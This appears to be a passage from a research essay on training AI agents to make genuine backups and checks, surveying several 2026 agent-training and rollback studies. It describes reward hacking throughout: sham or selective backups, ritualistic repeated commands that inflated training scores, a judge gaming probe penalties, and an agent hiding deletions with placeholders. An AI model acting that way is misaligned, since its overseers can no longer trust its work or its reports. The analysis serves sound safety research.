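The evidence for this kind of training is indirect. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a model that operates a computer through its screen. After training on 8,577 recordings of recovery from earlier errors, the model completed 24.5% of tasks at least once in three tries, up from 9.2%. Training on a similar amount of text from ordinary successes helped much less. The model imitated the recovery recordings instead of earning rewards, and the errors were not staged data losses. The result suggests that practice at recovery is useful, but it doesn't show that a reward for restored data would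 prevent sham precautions.

An agent can exploit such a reward by copying everything. To discourage this, the developer can deduct points for storage. At 0.001 points per gigabyte, the agent loses 0.002 points for a 2 GB database dump and 0.4 for a copy of the server's whole 400 GB disk. This deduction doesn't account for every harm, since each extra copy of the customer records is another one that somebody could steal.

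The agent can also learn to protect only what the training software usually destroys. Suppose the software stages a loss in 25% of attempts, and 90% of those losses hit the customer table while the rest hit the orders table. Backing up either table deducts 0.05 points. Protecting the customer table saves an expected 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 points per attempt, but protecting the orders table saves only 0.025, so the agent scores best by leaving the orders table unprotected. If the software destroyed each table equally often, both backups would be worth making. Similarly, the agent may learn to guard against only the threats it meets in training. If it trains only on disk failures, it has no reason to store backups where its own credentials can't reach them.

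Partial credit creates another loophole. If the shop has 10 million rows of page views and 5,000 rows of customers, an agent that saves only the page views can restore 99.95% of the rows. The developer has to weight the data by what the shop would lose without it.

The agent must also have no access to the record that the software compares with the restored data. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* adds that matching bytes show only that the copy is accurate, not that the system restored from the right source. It also warns against judging a component by a standard that the component itself supplies.

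### Limiting what a step can earn

Some useful steps, such as reading a preview or running tests, produce nothing that can be restored. A developer can still reward them, but keep the reward small and penalise pointless repetition. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) does both for agents that repair software and work on a command line.

The agent first writes a plan. A language model then assigns each of the agent's later steps to a stage of the plan, such as reproducing a bug or testing a repair. Code checks whether the stage met its goal where it can, partly in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A language model judges the rest. Each step in the stage then scores

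outcome + w × stage.

- outcome is 1 if the whole task succeeds and −1 if it fails.
- stage is 1 if the stage met its goal and −1 if it did not.
- w is 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one.

A separate check can only subtract. If a step matches one of six patterns of empty activity, its score falls to −1, unless it was already lower:

| | Stage goal met | Stage goal missed | Step penalised |
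|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Task fails | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

The stage reward is at most half the outcome reward, so an agent can't make up for a failed task by meeting every stage's goal. The stage and step scores apply only when either no attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. In other groups, the outcome alone determines the score.

The cap would do little to prevent sham backups. If the shop's plan included a backup stage and the judge accepted an empty file, each step in that stage would score 1.5 instead of 0.5. The agent nearly always finishes the shop's task, so the stage rewards would apply. When every attempt succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the cap's effect, so an even split between scores of 1.05 and 0.95 gives the same advantages as one between 1.5 and 0.5.

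### Ritual checks in a trained agent

Wang, Friedland and colleagues added the step penalties because they expected trouble with the language-model judge. If a stage called for repeated attempts at a repair, an agent might rerun the same test several times without fixing anything, behaviour they call ritualistic.

They then observed this when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with the outcome and stage rewards but without the step penalties. The model repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training. It also printed fixed text and ran placeholder commands, which filled its transcripts and did little to solve the tasks. Almost all of this disappeared with the penalties. The model trained without them made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with them and solved 49.4% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0%.

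The original model had solved 44.0%, so the score rose even as useless precautions became more common. A developer who watched only the score would have thought training was going well.

This is stronger evidence than Luo and colleagues' finding that agents nearly always check their work, because it shows empty steps increasing during training that rewarded steps. But the comparison had no model trained on outcomes alone, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the stage reward. It also covers code tests, not backups, and compares only two short training runs.

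The six penalties apply to:

- the third run in a row of the same command;
- commands that do nothing or only wait, such as `true` or `sleep 30`;
- commands that only print fixed text;
- scripts that only print fixed text;
- any step except the last that contains no command;
- repeating a command within a stage when the agent has changed nothing in between.

None of these rules would catch a database dump with a wrong password. An agent that took needless snapshots could probably evade the rules by giving each snapshot a new name. The rules could also penalize real caution, such as running `sleep` while waiting for the first full backup that point-in-time recovery needs.

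Another language model reviewed 5,912 of the judge's stage rewards and found 4.84% of them wrong, most often because the transcript was too long for the judge to read in full. That rate is low, but models tend to learn during training to exploit errors that raise their reward. The method also needs language models to interpret the plan and the steps of every attempt. Even so, the full method raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on TerminalBench-2.1 from 69.6% to 77.3%, which suggests that rewards for steps can be worth these difficulties when most of the steps affect the result.

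### Charging for a check

A developer can also charge for each check, so that an agent gains by checking only when it might learn something useful. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, use such a price to train a judge, which decides whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge can rely on screenshots or ask a second model, the probe, to inspect the computer. Its reward depends on its verdict and on whether it used the probe at all:

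| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

A judge that reaches no verdict scores −1.0.

The scoring determines how sure the judge should be before it skips the probe. If it is right with probability p, a verdict without a probe scores 1.7p − 0.7 on average. A probe that always revealed the truth would guarantee 0.7, so the judge should use it whenever p is below about 82%. A probe that revealed nothing would average p − 0.3, which is better than no probe when p is below about 57%. A very uncertain judge can gain by requesting a useless probe because the request alone reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict. The loophole is small because a judge choosing between two verdicts can pick the likelier one and be right at least half the time.

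VeriCUA's verdicts matched those of the programs that check the tasks 74.1% of the time on average across three benchmarks. GPT-5.4's verdicts, with the same probes and some examples, matched 68.7% of the time and used about twice as much probe text. With VeriCUA's verdicts as rewards, another agent solved 17 of 74 held-out tasks at least once in four tries, up from 13. Wang and colleagues did not compare this reward with one that ignored probes, so the probes may account for only part of the gain.

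An agent that previews its own deletions needs a different table, because deleting the wrong folder is much worse than leaving the right one alone. The following invented numbers extend the earlier example, in which 5% of paths are wrong and a dry run reveals 90% of them. The dry run now costs 0.1 points. One version also reduces the penalty for a wrong deletion if the agent ran a preview first, as VeriCUA does for wrong verdicts:

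| | No dry run | Dry run, reduced penalty | Dry run, full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the right folder | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leaves the folder alone | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Deletes the wrong folder | −10 | −8 | −10.1 |
| Average if the agent heeds the preview | n/a | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average if the agent always deletes | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

With the reduced penalty, an agent that does a dry run and ignores the result still scores slightly more than one that skips it. With the full penalty, a dry run raises the score only if the agent acts on what it learns.

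This table assumes that the developer and the agent both know the stakes. If the penalty for deleting the wrong folder is 0.2 because a script can rebuild it, skipping the dry run scores 0.94 and heeding it scores 0.85, so the agent should delete at once. Suppose that 95% of folders are disposable like this and the agent can't tell which. The average penalty for a wrong deletion is then 0.69, and the agent scores best on average by skipping the dry run for every folder, including the irreplaceable ones. Training tasks therefore need to include evidence of what a folder is worth, and the agent has to learn to look for it. An agent that can edit that evidence could also make a valuable folder look disposable.

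The penalty for each check also has to roughly match the time and resources the check uses. If the penalty is too high, the agent will learn to stop checking.

### Letting the harness take the snapshots

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a harness that runs the language model in one process and carries out its actions in another. The model can only propose actions. Before overwriting or deleting a file, the harness saves the file's contents where the agent can't change them. By default, it keeps at most 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, and a user can restore a file with one command.

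Fokou tested the harness by sending it harmful actions directly, as though an attacker controlled the model. It blocked 277 of 280 and let all 50 legitimate actions through. Its strictest setting blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. These results concern the harness's filters, and Fokou reports no test of whether the snapshots restored lost data.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested restoration in *AgentRewind*. Their system records the files in the agent's workspace and the text in its memory before each of the model's decisions. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point and restore both, keeping a note about what went wrong. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks without the system and 87.8% with it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. In another test, agents resumed from 50 points where an earlier run had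 failed repeatedly. They finished 30% of those tasks with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program and preserve six deliberately damaged image files. It ran a command in the wrong mode and overwrote all six. Without AgentRewind, the agent made replacements that behaved like the originals but did not match them, and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, but it went back to the moment before the command and recovered the originals without having taken a backup.

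Restoring the files was essential. When AgentRewind restored only the agent's memory, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. With prevention alone, where a guard model reviewed every command and blocked those it considered unsafe, the agent completed only 34.1% of the tasks.

The tests also gave the agent feedback that a shop could not provide. After each failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had missed. An agent that erases the wrong customers' addresses may get no such message, so it would have no reason to go back and correct the mistake.

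### What automatic snapshots miss

Neither system can undo an email, a payment or a change on someone else's server. Even inside the workspace, AgentRewind doesn't save files that hold passwords and other secrets, so it can't bring them back after a deletion. It also doesn't restore most file permissions, or the Git history of a project at the top level of the workspace.

A harness that takes snapshots only before destructive actions must also recognise those actions. Parallax doesn't inspect a script's contents before running it, so a command such as `python cleanup.py` might delete files without warning. AgentRewind avoids this problem by recording the workspace at every step. Parallax also keeps at most 100 snapshots, so a long run of trivial changes could push out the one that matters, as in the restic example.

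Automatic copies also need to be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), researchers damaged agents' own stored files and then tried to restore them. Ordinary copies were enough when the backups were left intact, but only protected copies survived attacks that also targeted the backups. The protected copies restored the files exactly after all eight attacks tested. In the main tests, every successful restore also erased a legitimate change made since the copy.

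Public reports suggest that recovery is much less reliable in everyday use than in experiments. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 reports of people using recovery features in coding agents and similar systems. Only 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure. Of the 15 reports about undoing an agent's changes, only one described a full recovery. One user of the coding tool Aider lost their own uncommitted work when they ran its undo command. Most of the reports come from public bug trackers, where people seldom write about an undo that worked, so these figures are not failure rates. None of the 38 systems in everyday use that Hapuarachchi examined could compensate for an agent's effects on outside services.

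Going back can even repeat those effects. *Always-On Agents* notes that after a restore, an agent may resend a request in slightly different words, so the outside service treats it as new. The harness needs a record of completed payments that survives the restore, so it can return the earlier result instead of sending the request again.

### Does a safety net make an agent careless?

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that easy rollbacks could give developers less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to monitor their agents. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, suggest that easy, reliable recovery could lead developers to neglect checking what the user wants. Both arguments are about people, and Bhatia and Neuman present theirs as a hypothesis.

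Training gives a similar reason to worry about agents. Suppose the harness can reverse 95% of losses. In the shop's case, a genuine backup lowered the agent's score by 0.05 points and worked 95% of the time. With this harness, a backup helps only with the other 5% of losses, so it saves at most 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 points per attempt, even if every attempt loses data. That is less than the 0.05 points the agent loses by making the backup, so it scores highest if it never makes one. It also has less reason to check a path before deleting a folder, because most mistakes no longer lower its score.

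Skipping the backup is sensible on that system. It becomes dangerous when the agent works on a system without automatic snapshots, as it probably will, or uses a route that the safeguards don't cover, as PocketOS's agent did. Before running a command, an agent therefore needs to find out whether a safeguard exists and covers that command. Developers can teach this by training the agent on some systems with snapshots and some without, and by leaving evidence it can use to tell them apart.

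*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes borrowing from insurance, for example by making users pay part of the cost of a rollback. Training could do the equivalent by deducting some points for every loss, even one that the harness reverses. The deduction should depend on the loss, not on the request for a rollback. Otherwise the agent could avoid the deduction by hiding the damage, as Tmax's agent tried to do when it replaced deleted documents with placeholders. The record of losses must also survive the rollback, or the agent could erase the evidence by requesting one.

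Neither Fokou nor Zhuang and colleagues measured whether agents became less careful. A researcher could run the same agent with and without automatic snapshots, tell it whether they were on, and compare how often it deleted files without checking them.

### Combining the options

Automatic snapshots are the best starting point for files and databases that the harness controls, because they don't depend on the agent's skill or honesty. But they can hide what the agent has learned, because if the harness restores the data after a staged loss, the agent earns the reward no matter what its own backup contained. So some training attempts have to run without the harness's snapshots, and the restore test has to use only the agent's copies.

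If the agent almost never makes a working backup, training with staged losses will have little good behaviour to reinforce. A developer could first train the agent on distilled examples of backups that restored the data, then use rewards to make the behaviour more common.

Penalizing dry runs also works only if the training system includes staged harm, such as a wrong path for the dry run to reveal. Otherwise the agent loses reward for every dry run and gains nothing from it. Penalties for repetition are easier to add because they require only the transcript, but they should exempt necessary waiting and never replace a restore test.

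A backup can't undo a sent email or a payment. For these actions, training can reward the agent for stopping when a preview shows the wrong recipient, and the harness can hold important messages until a person approves them.
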